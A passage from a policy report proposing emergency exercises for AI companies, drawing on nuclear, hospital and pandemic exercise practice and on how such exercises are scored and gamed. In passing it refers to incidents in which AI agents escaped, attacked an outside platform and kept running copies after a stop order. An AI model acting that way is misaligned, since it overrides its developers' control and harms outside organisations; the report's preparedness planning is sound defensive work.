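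The Illinois Department of Nuclear Safety had opposed the original request but accepted the compromise because of the drills. The NRC's *Production and Utilization Facilities; Emergency Planning and Preparedness Exercise Requirements* (1996) cites 14 years of experience in evaluating exercises but reports no measurement of how quickly skills fade. The NRC did not expect significant overall savings.

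One commenter also asked how many trained people would leave between exercises, and the NRC answered without giving a figure. As a rough estimate, if new people replaced a fifth of the emergency staff each year, 20% of the team would never have taken part in a plant exercise before the next yearly one. With an exercise every two years, the figure would be 36%, because only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the original team would remain. Drills can reach many of these newcomers, but only if the operator makes sure they attend.

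For AI companies, the useful part of the 1996 decision is replacing formal tests with coached practice. A company that dropped its exercises without replacing them would face the disadvantages that Pennsylvania feared.

### Hospitals and international exercises

NHS England, which runs the English health service, sets separate minimums for each type of exercise. Skryabina and colleagues list them:

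- a communication exercise every six months
- a tabletop exercise every year
- a major live exercise every three years
- a command-post exercise every three years

The cheapest exercise is therefore held six times as often as the most expensive. These frequencies are minimums. The hospitals in Manchester, for example, held two large exercises within a week in March 2017.

Governments use a similar arrangement for nuclear accidents that could affect several countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs "ConvEx" exercises at three levels of complexity. The first level tests whether national contact points, which must be available at all hours, can be reached through the emergency communication links. The IAEA's *Preparing to Assist in a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency Under all Circumstances* (2020) describes a second-level exercise that lasted three days and involved 35 countries.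 It went ahead in late March 2020, in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Third-level exercises take place every three to five years. In June 2025, over 75 countries and 10 international organisations responded for 36 hours to a simulated accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). A nuclear official from the United Arab Emirates, which hosted the 2021 exercise, told the IAEA that the exercise had "demanded significant efforts at all levels", but he encouraged other countries to volunteer.

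### A ladder for AI exercises

The table applies the same idea to AI. Its frequencies are a proposal that no regulator has adopted, and there is little evidence for calculating the right ones.

| Who takes part | What it tests | Proposed frequency | Who evaluates | What keeps people away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team | Whether the people on call can classify an alert, cut access and stop every copy | Monthly, and after major changes to systems | An engineer from another team | Other work |
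| The whole company, with its executives | Whether a warning reaches someone with authority, and who may approve a restart | Twice a year, once outside office hours | Internal auditors, joined once a year by an outside evaluator | Executives' diaries, fear of a written record of mistakes |
| Vendors, cloud hosts and likely victims | Whether organisations can combine evidence and cut off shared access | Yearly | One evaluator from each organisation and a neutral chair | Trade secrets, liability |
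| National authorities | Notification, legal powers, and help for a company that cannot cope | Every two years | An agency that does not regulate the company | Security clearances, fear of penalties |
| Other governments | Whether a warning crosses a border and the recipient acts on it | Every three to five years | A joint team or an international body | Secrecy and rivalry |

At the three outer levels, someone should also test the contact details every three months, because people change jobs.

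The first two levels run more often than their nuclear equivalents because AI systems change faster. A reactor works in much the same way for decades, while an AI company may replace its main model, test environments and monitoring within a year. For the same reason, changes at a company should prompt exercises in addition to the scheduled ones. A company that starts using a new outside tester, for example, could hold a short exercise with that firm before the first test. In the Irregular case, such an exercise might have prompted someone to check whether the models could reach the internet.

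Monthly drills can involve only part of the team. If 12 people share on-call duty and a different three take part each month, everyone has a turn within four months. The company-wide exercise should include some of the on-call staff, because executives who rehearse alone cannot find out whether a warning would reach them.

Planners will have trouble deciding which likely victims to invite, since OpenAI had no particular reason to expect that its agents would attack Hugging Face. They can start with the outside services that an escaped agent could most easily reach or use. In the 2026 incidents, these included a platform for sharing models, a public package registry and the developer of a software package service. One organisation of each type would be enough, because the aim is to practise warning an unfamiliar organisation quickly.

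Large cloud hosts serve several AI developers and could not take part fully in every exercise. They could follow the nuclear rule for authorities that cover several plants, taking part fully with one developer every two years and joining the others by phone. A controller can play any organisation that declines, but the players will then not learn how it would really behave.

### Trade secrets, lawsuits and security clearances

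An AI company may not want a supplier or competitor to see how its monitoring works or learn that it has an unreleased model. Planners can avoid much of this disclosure by using an invented model in the scenario and giving players only the information that the real organisations would have to exchange, such as account names, network addresses and times. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests tiered access for the more sensitive material, so that many organisations could read the scenarios but only a few could read each other's planned responses.

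Liability is harder to deal with. An after-action report that describes a weakness can be used against the company in court if the weakness later causes harm, and California argues in its suit against OpenAI that the July attack was foreseeable. Company lawyers may therefore prefer a vague report or no exercise at all. Legislators could bar the use of exercise reports in lawsuits, but that would also protect companies that found a fault and ignored it. A narrower rule might protect a report only while the company is working to repair the fault by an agreed deadline. The EU's Code of Practice offers a partial precedent. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that, under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

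Security clearance matters mainly at the national level. An intelligence agency may learn that someone has stolen a model, but the engineer who could revoke the thief's access may not be cleared to see the evidence. An exercise that used only public information would be easier to organise but would leave out this problem. Planners could have an official phone the company and say that an account is compromised, without explaining how the government knows. The players would have to decide whether to cut off the account, and the officials would learn how little they could say and still get a useful response.

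### Agreeing on plans before the exercise

Even if these obstacles were smaller, companies would probably hold too few joint exercises. Mengesha argues that a company that prepares for coordinated emergencies pays the cost itself, while the benefits are spread among many others. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the preparation to others. Companies may also prefer vague plans, because a published commitment limits what managers can do later and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators.

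Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run:

1. An independent panel writes a set of emergency scenarios.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The authority compares the plans and looks for gaps, duplicated work and conflicts.
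4. Exercises and real incidents then show which scenarios the panel should change.

Organisations with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or public computing power. They might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

With these plans on file, a joint exercise could start from commitments that conflict. For example, a developer's plan might rely on its cloud host to shut down hardware within an hour, while the host's plan requires a court order first. The authority could spot the conflict on paper, and the exercise could test how the two companies resolve it. Exercises would also expose what Mengesha calls "performative compliance", in which an organisation files a detailed plan that it cannot or does not intend to carry out.

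The registry is less useful for failures nobody has foreseen, because participants would file plans for scenarios the panel had already imagined. Mengesha accepts that the set of scenarios could be too narrow. Companies could reduce this problem by also filing plans for general conditions, such as losing the ability to stop one of their models, whatever the cause.

China's emergency system already assigns responsibilities in advance. It divides the handling of any disaster into four phases, in which the authorities try to prevent it and prepare for it, watch for early signs, respond, and then rebuild and learn from what happened. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines from September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI, with four levels of severity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency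 Preparedness in China* adds that developers and the authorities should set up dedicated channels before an emergency, and that companies could vet outside experts in advance. It also finds that China's current measures mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and do less about catastrophes.

The same paper puts regular tabletop exercises in the recovery phase, where staff would replay past incidents and near misses to remember the lessons. These exercises are sensible, but they rehearse only failures that have already happened. Exercises with invented or unexplained causes belong in the first phase, when the authorities can still change their plans easily.

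Coordination between rival governments has barely begun. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency games had wanted a private channel to Beijing, and the new one could meet part of that need if both sides know who answers it and which events justify using it. An unannounced test message, like those in the IAEA's lowest level of exercise, would be a modest way to check this without requiring either government to reveal what its AI systems can do.

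Mengesha considers worldwide coordination unrealistic while governments distrust each other, and recommends starting within one country or between partners such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Their procedures would need to be compatible but not identical, so that other countries could join later. But an AI system spreading between computers would not stay inside a group of allies, so the US–China channel would matter even if it could carry only a short warning.

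### When a large exercise becomes a performance

A fair objection to large exercises is that they become performances. Everyone knows the date, senior people attend, and no agency wants to embarrass another in front of them. US nuclear operators must send their scenarios to the NRC at least 60 days before the main exercise. Before the 2011 reforms, they had also learned to write scenarios that let evaluators check off every task. An AI company could similarly spend weeks preparing executives to do well in one exercise and neglect the engineers who would receive the first alert.

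Graded participation is a partial answer, because most of the learning happens in small drills, where staff can make mistakes without being graded and an instructor can stop to explain. The large exercise is then mainly a check on whether the organisations can work together. Planners can make it harder to rehearse for by varying the scenario, withholding it from all players, and starting at an hour only a few people know. A bad result should also have consequences. If a nuclear exercise does not test the emergency plan satisfactorily, the NRC can require a remedial one, with enough state and local participation to show that the authorities have corrected the faults.

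Exercises at the top levels will still be partly for show, especially if ministers or chief executives take part. Planners can hold the working exercise without an audience and brief the press and politicians afterwards. Even an over-rehearsed exercise can introduce a cloud provider's night manager to the official who might have to call, but a quarterly phone test would do that for much less money. If an exercise achieves nothing more than such introductions, the organisers should cancel the next one and spend the time on drills.

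## Scoring an exercise and fixing what it finds

When nobody knows the cause of an emergency, evaluators can't mark players against a single right answer. In the database exercise, one team might save the clinics' records because it happened to guess correctly that an intruder was responsible, while another might make better decisions and lose more data. Evaluators can still score what players do before anyone finds the cause, provided they write down the standard before play begins.

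### What to measure

| Measure | How evaluators score it | In the database exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Time to declaration | Minutes from the first sign, and from the moment the evidence meets a threshold | First sign at 05:00, threshold at 05:35 |
| Correct emergency class | Comparison with the class the planners expected, given what players could see | Alert by 05:50, company emergency if deletions resume |
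| Time to isolate the system | Minutes from the order until the last agent loses access, confirmed by a source other than the stop tool | Includes agents using the spare key |
| Complete notification | Share of listed recipients who received what they needed | Clinics, other affected customers, cloud provider |
| False declarations | Class declared in false-alarm exercises, and time taken to stand down | The version in which the senior engineer approved the deletions |
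| Noticing that the plan no longer fits | Minutes from the inject that breaks the plan until a player points it out | The 07:00 instruction to restore data with the agents |

Scorers should measure the time to declaration from both the first sign of the problem and the final alert, because each measurement can reveal a different delay. If OpenAI had timed its July response only from the final alert, it would have counted a few hours and missed the weeks since one of its teams first saw an agent online.

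Evaluators should judge the class by what players knew at the time. To avoid hindsight bias, planners can write the expected class beside each inject. Suppose players declare an alert at 05:30, and five minutes later the senior engineer explains that she approved the deletions. The alert was false, but declaring it may have been reasonable. If players chose the wrong class because they never asked for an available log, evaluators can record the failure to ask as a separate fault.

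The NRC's inspectors check that each outside organisation named in the plan learns at least the emergency class within 15 minutes of the declaration. The NRC tells them to assess a delay that the plant could have prevented, such as one caused by an old phone list, as a failure to comply. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2018) proposed that plants should not have to score entries on the notification form that the authorities do not need to protect the public. An AI company could similarly ask the organisations it would probably notify beforehand which facts they would act on, and score only those.

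The last measure in the table is the hardest to score and probably the most relevant to unforeseen failures. *Request for NRC Staff Feedback on Proposed Metrics* (Young, 2023) sets out the nuclear industry's proposed measures for new types of reactor. One criterion is whether staff improvise a repair in good time when their procedures are ineffective or insufficient. Evaluators of an AI exercise should also record when players abandon a plan that still works.

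### The nuclear performance indicator

The NRC combines several such judgements into one number for each plant. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) describes the drill and exercise performance indicator. Staff have an "opportunity" each time they must classify an emergency, notify the authorities or recommend how to protect the public. The score is:

(timely and accurate actions ÷ all opportunities) × 100

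The score covers the previous eight quarters and includes drills, exercises and real emergencies. At 90% or above, the plant is in the green band, and the NRC leaves the operator to correct its own mistakes under normal inspection. Below 90% the plant is in the white band, which brings closer oversight. Below 70% it is in the yellow band, and the NRC gets involved in the corrections. There is no red band, because the agency thinks inspectors are better placed to identify performance that bad.

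The NRC derived these thresholds from inspection reports for 1994 to 1997. It found 51 failures in about 1,410 opportunities, which gives a success rate of 96%, but it had to assume that inspectors had reported every significant mistake. It subtracted one estimated standard deviation, 9.7 percentage points, and rounded up to 90%. Subtracting three standard deviations gave about 67%, which it rounded up to 70%.

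The NRC acknowledged that this use of the standard deviation might not be rigorous. It expected a typical plant to have about 60 opportunities a year, or 120 over the scoring period. If a plant's staff succeed 96% of the time and each result is independent, chance alone would usually move the score by only about two points. The 90% threshold is therefore lenient enough that a plant whose staff failed twice as often as the average would usually stay in the green band.

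### How to get a good score without being good

Operators can raise the indicator by choosing easier scenarios. Suppose a team classifies 99% of obvious emergencies correctly but only 60% of ambiguous ones. If one opportunity in ten is ambiguous, the team scores about 95% and stays in the green band. If half are ambiguous, the same team scores about 80% and falls into the white band. Adding ambiguous cases can therefore lower an operator's score even though it makes the exercises more useful.

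The NRC's 96% average came from the years when exercises followed a predictable pattern, so it may partly reflect how easy those exercises were. AI companies could report the score for ambiguous scenarios separately and have someone outside the response team choose those scenarios. A combined average would mostly reflect how many ambiguous and how many clear scenarios the planners chose.

Extra drills also improve the score. A plant that makes six mistakes in one exercise scores 85% if it has 40 opportunities in the period, but 95% if it has 120. The NRC considered limiting the number of opportunities that count, but decided the incentive was useful because more drills make staff more proficient. That is reasonable if the extra drills are as demanding as the others.

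A plant could also coach one team through repeated rehearsals and score only that team. To prevent this, the NRC has a second indicator that measures the share of key emergency staff who took part in a drill, exercise or real event in the same eight quarters. A plant enters the white band if that share is below 80% and the yellow band if it is below 60%. Inspectors also look for controllers who hide a weakness by prompting a player.

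AI companies should count false declarations separately, because a team that declares an emergency in every exercise will never miss a real one. Nuclear operators must count real emergencies and may not remove an opportunity because staff performed badly. But in *Counting of DEP Opportunities from an Actual Emergency* (2019), the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed leaving out any emergency that the operator declared and later retracted. This would avoid scoring staff on an emergency that never existed, but it would also remove the false alarm from the record.

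### How little a clean record proves

Even an honest perfect score is weak evidence when there have been few trials. Let *p* be the probability that a team makes a wrong declaration. If trials are independent, the probability of *n* correct declarations in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives:

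*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 20 correct declarations in 20 trials, *p* is about 14%. The team's true error rate might be far lower, but the team could also be wrong about one time in seven and have been lucky in these trials.

| Correct declarations, no failures | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A company that tested one declaration a month would need almost five years without a mistake to rule out a failure rate above 5%. By then, its staff and systems would have changed so much that the early results would be weak evidence about the current team.

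The trials are also rarely independent. If a team makes 20 declarations in two exercises, one early misunderstanding can spoil ten of them, or one helpful clue can make them easy. In the worst case, the 20 declarations amount to only two trials, and the possible failure rate is 78%. The formula also covers only emergencies like those in the exercises, so it cannot estimate how a team would handle a failure nobody has imagined.

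Young proposes counting failures instead of calculating percentages from small numbers. Operators would count how many times staff failed each objective over eight quarters, with at least two attempts at each. One failure in a group of related objectives would be acceptable, but two would require action. This suits an AI company that runs a few exercises a year, because its managers can investigate each failure individually, which is more useful than deciding whether 83% is a bad score.

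### Kirkpatrick's four levels

In 1959 the American training specialist Donald Kirkpatrick began to publish a way of evaluating training at four levels. For an AI exercise, the levels would be:

1. **Reaction:** whether participants found the exercise useful. A questionnaire at the end can measure this.
2. **Learning:** whether they know or can do more than before. Evaluators can give engineers a new set of ambiguous logs before and after the exercise and compare the classes they choose.
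3. **Behaviour:** whether they act differently at work. The company can check months later whether on-call staff pass on real alerts sooner.
4. **Results:** whether the organisation suffers less harm, for example because it contains real incidents faster.

Most published evaluations rely heavily on the first level. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies, ten of which described a single exercise. Most drew their lessons from participants' feedback or the organisers' own reflections. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. One of the more thorough evaluations, of a virtual tabletop exercise on emergencies involving children, used independent observers and surveyed participants again after one month and six months.

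A questionnaire is cheap, and participants can fill it in before they leave. Evaluators have to return months later to measure behaviour, when some participants have changed jobs. Measuring results requires real emergencies, which are rare, and a comparison with staff who did not take part. Participants may also enjoy an exercise because it went smoothly, so a company that designs for good feedback could end up with easy scenarios that inflate its other scores.

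### From a finding to a retest

A score is only useful if somebody fixes the faults behind it. After the exercise, each finding gets an owner, a deadline and a retest. For example, a drill might show that two little-used copies of a model kept running for 40 minutes after the order to stop, because the inventory of running copies did not include them. The head of infrastructure gets 30 days to correct the inventory. For the retest, a controller hides two different copies and asks another on-call engineer to stop everything.

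The company should close a finding only when the retest succeeds. If it closes findings when the owner reports the work finished, it will know how many tasks staff have completed but not whether those tasks solved the problem. The NRC once considered scoring plants on how many corrections they finished on time, but rejected the idea because plants recorded corrections in very different ways and had no common standard for "on time".

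Under Young's proposal, a plant with two failures in a group of objectives would have to show within 90 days that its corrections worked. One successful retest is only modest evidence that a correction worked, as the 95% in the first row of the table suggests. The NRC likewise tells its inspectors to look at the whole history, because a single success, for instance by one well-drilled team, does not necessarily show that the plant has solved a problem, and a single recurrence does not automatically mean that the correction failed.

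The person responsible for fixing a finding may also leave before it is fixed. Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises*, interviewed 23 Iranian health managers with experience of disaster exercises. The managers described high turnover, new managers who did not inherit their predecessors' knowledge, and exercises that produced no plan for corrections. A company can reduce the effects of the first two problems by assigning each finding to a post, so that the next person in the job inherits the deadline for fixing it.

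### Exercise Cygnus

The British government held Exercise Cygnus, a simulation of a severe influenza pandemic, from 18 to 20 October 2016. Over 950 people took part. The main conclusion, according to an official summary published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), was that the country's command structures were sound, but its plans, policies and capability were "not currently sufficient" for a severe pandemic. The exercise produced 22 lessons.

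Several of the lessons were hard to carry out or check. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) recommended in Lesson 21 that seven government departments jointly review how the country would manage a large number of deaths, but it put none of them in charge. Lesson 22, on prisons, stated only that pandemic plans and guidance needed "further work", and did not name anyone to do it. Neither lesson had a deadline. Public Health England suggested that the appropriate organisations review the lessons and decide whether any more action was needed.

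In October 2020 the government told Parliament that it had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). The problems may not have been solved, because almost any activity counts as acting on a request for "further work". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) concluded that the country had not learned enough from past exercises. The Inquiry also heard that officials had kept the lessons secret from local government, as Peters reported in the news article *Lloyd*.

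Acting on all 22 lessons would still have left large gaps. Cygnus was an influenza exercise, and its planners did not design it to find ways to prevent widespread transmission. The Inquiry found that the government had never properly assessed the side effects of measures such as lockdowns, which contributed to a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020. An after-action report usually covers only the weaknesses that the scenario exposed, so planners also need to ask what the exercise did not test.

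The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It said each government should publish its findings within three months of an exercise and a plan of specific actions within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. One online archive would hold the reports and plans. The Inquiry also gave the governments six months to respond to its recommendations. The UK Government (2025) issued progress updates in June 2025, including on holding regular exercises and publishing their lessons. Such updates can show delays, but only another exercise can test whether the changes work.

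### Who should evaluate AI exercises

A company's own staff understand its systems best but have reasons to overlook embarrassing faults. Outside evaluators are freer to criticise but may miss technical problems. The NRC uses both at nuclear plants. A plant's staff first critique their own performance, and the inspectors don't disclose the weaknesses they noticed until the plant's managers have approved that critique. If the critique missed one of those weaknesses, the inspectors have found a problem with the plant's self-evaluation as well as the weakness itself.

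AI companies could easily copy this. Comparing two independent lists also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both sides missed. If the company finds 12 faults, outsiders find 10 and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. The lists contain 16 different faults, so about four remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to notice the same obvious faults.

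The evaluators now working inside AI companies are natural candidates for the outside role. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

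Embedded evaluators could watch an unannounced drill without the company warning anyone of a visit, and could check later whether staff had made the promised repairs. But they depend on the company for access and may grow reluctant to criticise colleagues they see every day. The terms of their access might also exclude the response to an emergency, as METR's did when its researchers investigated the July break-in. Companies should include exercises in the agreed scope and add a specialist who has evaluated exercises in nuclear power or health care, since experts on AI models may know little about running an emergency.

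Embedded evaluators also lack the power to make a company repeat a failed exercise, which the NRC has over nuclear plants. A government agency could hold that power without running the exercises. The NRC is moving toward this for security drills, which test a nuclear plant's guards against a mock attack. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that operators will lead these drills while the agency observes, after a transition ending by 2028. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, justified wider cuts to inspection partly by the industry's improved safety record. No AI company yet has a comparable record, so outsiders should choose at least some of the scenarios for AI companies' exercises.

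### What to publish

A company should not publish a weakness that attackers could use until the weakness is fixed, or reveal a scenario before the exercise. The NRC keeps nuclear scenarios confidential until the exercise is over, and may then release them after checking for sensitive information.

Most other results are safe to release. Within three months of an exercise, a company could publish:

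- the type of exercise, and whether staff knew the date
- which teams and outside organisations took part
- the measured times and the number of false declarations
- the number of findings, how many have passed a retest and how many are overdue
- any redactions the company required in the evaluators' report

Other developers, testing firms and cloud providers need more detail, because they may have the same fault. Irregular's customers took seven weeks to disclose their incidents, and could have done so sooner if they had agreed beforehand to use a shared archive like the one the Inquiry proposed.

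Publishing scores also gives companies more reason to choose easy scenarios. A company that reports a 40-minute shutdown could look worse than a rival that reports four minutes, even if the first team had to find hidden copies at three in the morning and the second had rehearsed the same task all week. Evaluators should therefore publish a short description of each scenario's difficulty alongside the result, and regulators should not rank companies by scores from different exercises.

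## Whether exercises improve real response

The evidence that exercises improve response to real emergencies is mixed, and nearly all of it comes from fields other than AI. A company can score its exercises honestly, fix every fault they reveal and still not know whether its staff will do better in a real emergency. Governments and hospitals spend a great deal on exercises, assuming that staff will.

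### Why it is hard to find out

Large emergencies are rare, and researchers cannot rerun one with staff who missed the exercise. They have to wait for an emergency that comes soon enough after an exercise for people to remember both.

The people who take part in exercises are not a random sample. Managers tend to send staff who already have emergency duties, and keen staff volunteer. If these people later perform well, their experience may explain it better than the exercise does. Comparisons between organisations have the same problem, because a hospital that holds many exercises may also have more staff and better managers.

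Most studies rely on how prepared participants say they feel. Confidence can help in an emergency, but a confident team can still be wrong. People who have given up a day for an exercise also have a reason to believe it was worthwhile.

Comparing participants with their colleagues also understates the benefit of an exercise. If planners correct a wrong number in a contact list, everyone who later uses the list benefits, including staff who never attended.

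### The hospitals in the Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people as the audience left a concert at Manchester Arena. Two months earlier, staff from the region's health services had taken part in Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise, and Exercise Socrates, which ran in real time. Skryabina and colleagues therefore had an unusual chance to study whether the exercises had helped staff respond.

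Between August and December 2017, researchers surveyed healthcare staff who had responded to the Manchester bombing or to two attacks in London that year. Of the 86 who replied, 79 had responded in Manchester. Thirty-six of the 86 had taken part in a recent exercise, three of them in London, and 50 had not. The two groups did not differ significantly in role, education or years of experience. Staff rated many aspects of the response, with higher scores meaning better.

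| What staff rated | Took part in an exercise (36) | Did not (50) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own training | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
| Their team's training | 3.36 | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.51 |
| Their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.86 |
| Their organisation's external communication | 3.42 | 3.64 | 0.41 |
| Clear about their main role | 92% | 90% | 0.79 |

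The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups were really the same. The researchers made 18 comparisons, and only the rating of personal training differed significantly. That difference is unlikely to be a fluke, because its *p*-value was 0.001 and the usual correction for 18 comparisons lowers the threshold to about 0.003. But it is also the least surprising result in the table, since it shows that people who had recently had more training said their training had prepared them better.

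The two groups gave almost the same rating of how well they had actually responded. The exercises could still have had an effect, because with so few people the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.2 points in favour of those who had not taken part and 0.5 points in favour of those who had. Staff who had missed the exercises could also follow colleagues who had attended, which would narrow the gap. One doctor recalled other consultants saying they were glad to have had someone there who knew what to do.

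Among both those who had taken part in an exercise and those who had not, 79% said they had followed their organisation's major-incident plan. Those who had taken part more often reported that the response had revealed limitations in the plan (86% against 64%), and more often understood how their organisation would address them (89% against 62%).

Skryabina and colleagues also asked participants whether the exercise had made a difference to their ability to respond. Of the people who had attended Socrates, 24 of 28 said yes, compared with five of 13 for Elsa. Among people who had attended only one of the two, the figures were 19 of 20 for Socrates and two of five for Elsa. This suggests that acting out a response prepares people better than discussing it. However, the group that attended only Elsa was very small, and Elsa was mainly for commanders, who may have needed different things from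 an exercise than staff treating patients.

The most convincing evidence comes from telephone interviews with 21 of the Manchester responders, 13 of whom had attended an exercise. Several described a specific decision they would have made differently without the exercises. One had learned to keep operating-theatre space free for patients with head injuries. One hospital moved patients through in one direction and treated injured parents together with their children. Staff had found a problem with supplying blood during an exercise and fixed it before the bombing. Ambulance controllers did not have to ask each hospital how many patients it could take, because the new distribution plan had already set the numbers. According to one interviewee, the health services would not have used that plan, which was still a draft on the night, without the confidence they had gained from Exercise Socrates.

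Skryabina and colleagues conclude that their study provides "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. Their data do not support that claim, because they consist entirely of participants' own accounts, given three to seven months later, with no measured times or patient outcomes. Hospitals passed on the survey link, and participants chose whether to reply. Three of the five researchers worked for the public health department that delivered the exercises, although they were not on the delivery teams. The researchers also credit the exercises with success at all four of Kirkpatrick's levels, but for the highest, results, they rely on participants' belief that the changes saved lives. The exercises probably changed some important decisions, but nobody has measured how much patients benefited.

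The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by Sir John Saunders, provides some independent support. It accepted that the draft hospital plan, almost certainly the one the exercises had tested, had worked well. Casualties went to the hospitals best equipped for their injuries, and staff there were ready for them. But the Inquiry was concerned about how long patients had waited before leaving for hospital.

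### The emergency services at the scene

Much of the response at Manchester Arena after the 2017 bombing failed in ways that an earlier exercise had shown. In May 2016 the emergency services held Exercise Winchester Accord, which simulated a terrorist attack at the Trafford Centre shopping mall in Manchester. In the exercise, the police's force duty officer, the inspector who commands the first stage of a response, had more to do than one person could manage.

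The same thing happened a year later in a real attack. The duty officer declared Operation Plato, the national plan for responding to armed terrorists on the move, but did not tell the ambulance and fire services. Twenty-six minutes after the explosion, other responders were struggling to reach him by phone. The Inquiry found that he had overlooked the notification because he was overburdened, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022). He disputed this, telling the Inquiry that he had deliberately withheld the declaration because he feared the other services would not send key responders into the room where the bomb had exploded.

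Only three paramedics entered that room to treat people. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried casualties out on advertising boards and crowd barriers. The fire service had suitable stretchers, but its crews took more than two hours to arrive. They had also arrived 90 minutes late in the 2016 exercise, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*. The Manchester Arena Inquiry concluded that one of the 22 people who died would probably have survived if the emergency response had been better. The Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* described the service's response as "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective".

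Greater Manchester Police noticed the overload in Winchester Accord but did not recognise that it could happen anywhere. *A Litany of Failure*, a commentary on the Inquiry's report, explains that the exercise was partly a test of whether the duty officer could work from the force's headquarters instead of its control room, and the police blamed the overload on that arrangement. *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021) reports that the police inspectorate warned an assistant chief constable about the same risk in November 2016. In 2022 the force accepted that it had not acted on what it learned from earlier exercises.

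*A Litany of Failure* counts more than 100 relevant police exercises in the two years before the bombing. Yet by May 2017 the force had three different plans for Operation Plato, and officers in vital roles disagreed about which one applied. The number of exercises is therefore a poor guide to readiness. Some key staff had never practised with the others, and the fire service had repeatedly left its separate control room out of joint exercises. The Inquiry recommended including control room operators and ambulance staff without specialist training. It also asked national bodies to consider regular "high-fidelity training", which would reproduce the stress and pace of an attack without notice.

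The hospitals and the services at the scene responded to the same bombing on the same night, but the comparison is not a clean experiment because the hospitals had an easier job. They worked in their own buildings, knew that casualties were coming, and did not have to decide whether a gunman was still nearby. They had also held an exercise two months before, fixed faults, and used the plan they had tested, while the police had explained away a warning from a year earlier. Better follow-up probably accounts for some of the difference between the responses, but nobody can say how much.

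### High drill scores and late declarations

US nuclear plants allow a more direct comparison between exercises and real events, because the NRC checks how staff classify emergencies in both. The NRC reported in the Federal Register that it had found 13 real events between 2000 and 2009 in which plant staff declared an emergency too late or not at all. Over the same period, scores for classifying emergencies in drills and exercises stayed high.

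The late declarations all concerned the two lowest emergency classes, and none of the events required action to protect the public. But the NRC worried that declarations might also be late in a worse accident. It had warned plants about late declarations in 1985 and published a 15-minute goal in 1995. Neither the goal nor the performance indicator based on it had prevented delays, so in 2011 the agency legally required plants to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes.

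The 13 events do not give a failure rate because the NRC does not say how many real emergencies there were in those years. If staff failed as often in real emergencies as in the exercises used to set the indicator's thresholds, about 4% of the time, 13 failures would correspond to about 325 emergencies. If there were fewer, staff did worse in real emergencies than in exercises. The comparison is rough, but a plant with a nearly perfect drill score could still miss a declaration in a real emergency.

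Drills probably make staff look better prepared than they are, because everyone in a drill expects an emergency. A real event in the lowest classes may look like an ordinary fault that the next shift can repair. OpenAI's on-call staff may have read the June 2026 alert that way.

The NRC does not normally include emergency response when it calculates the risk of a reactor accident. It therefore has no standard estimate of how much harm exercises prevent, even though the nuclear industry has the longest record of compulsory exercises.

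### Fukushima and the emergency nobody practised

Japanese nuclear plants also held regular drills, but the drills at Fukushima Daiichi had not covered a long loss of all power. In 1990 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had advised that plant designers need not consider such a loss, because it expected engineers to restore a power line or a generator quickly.

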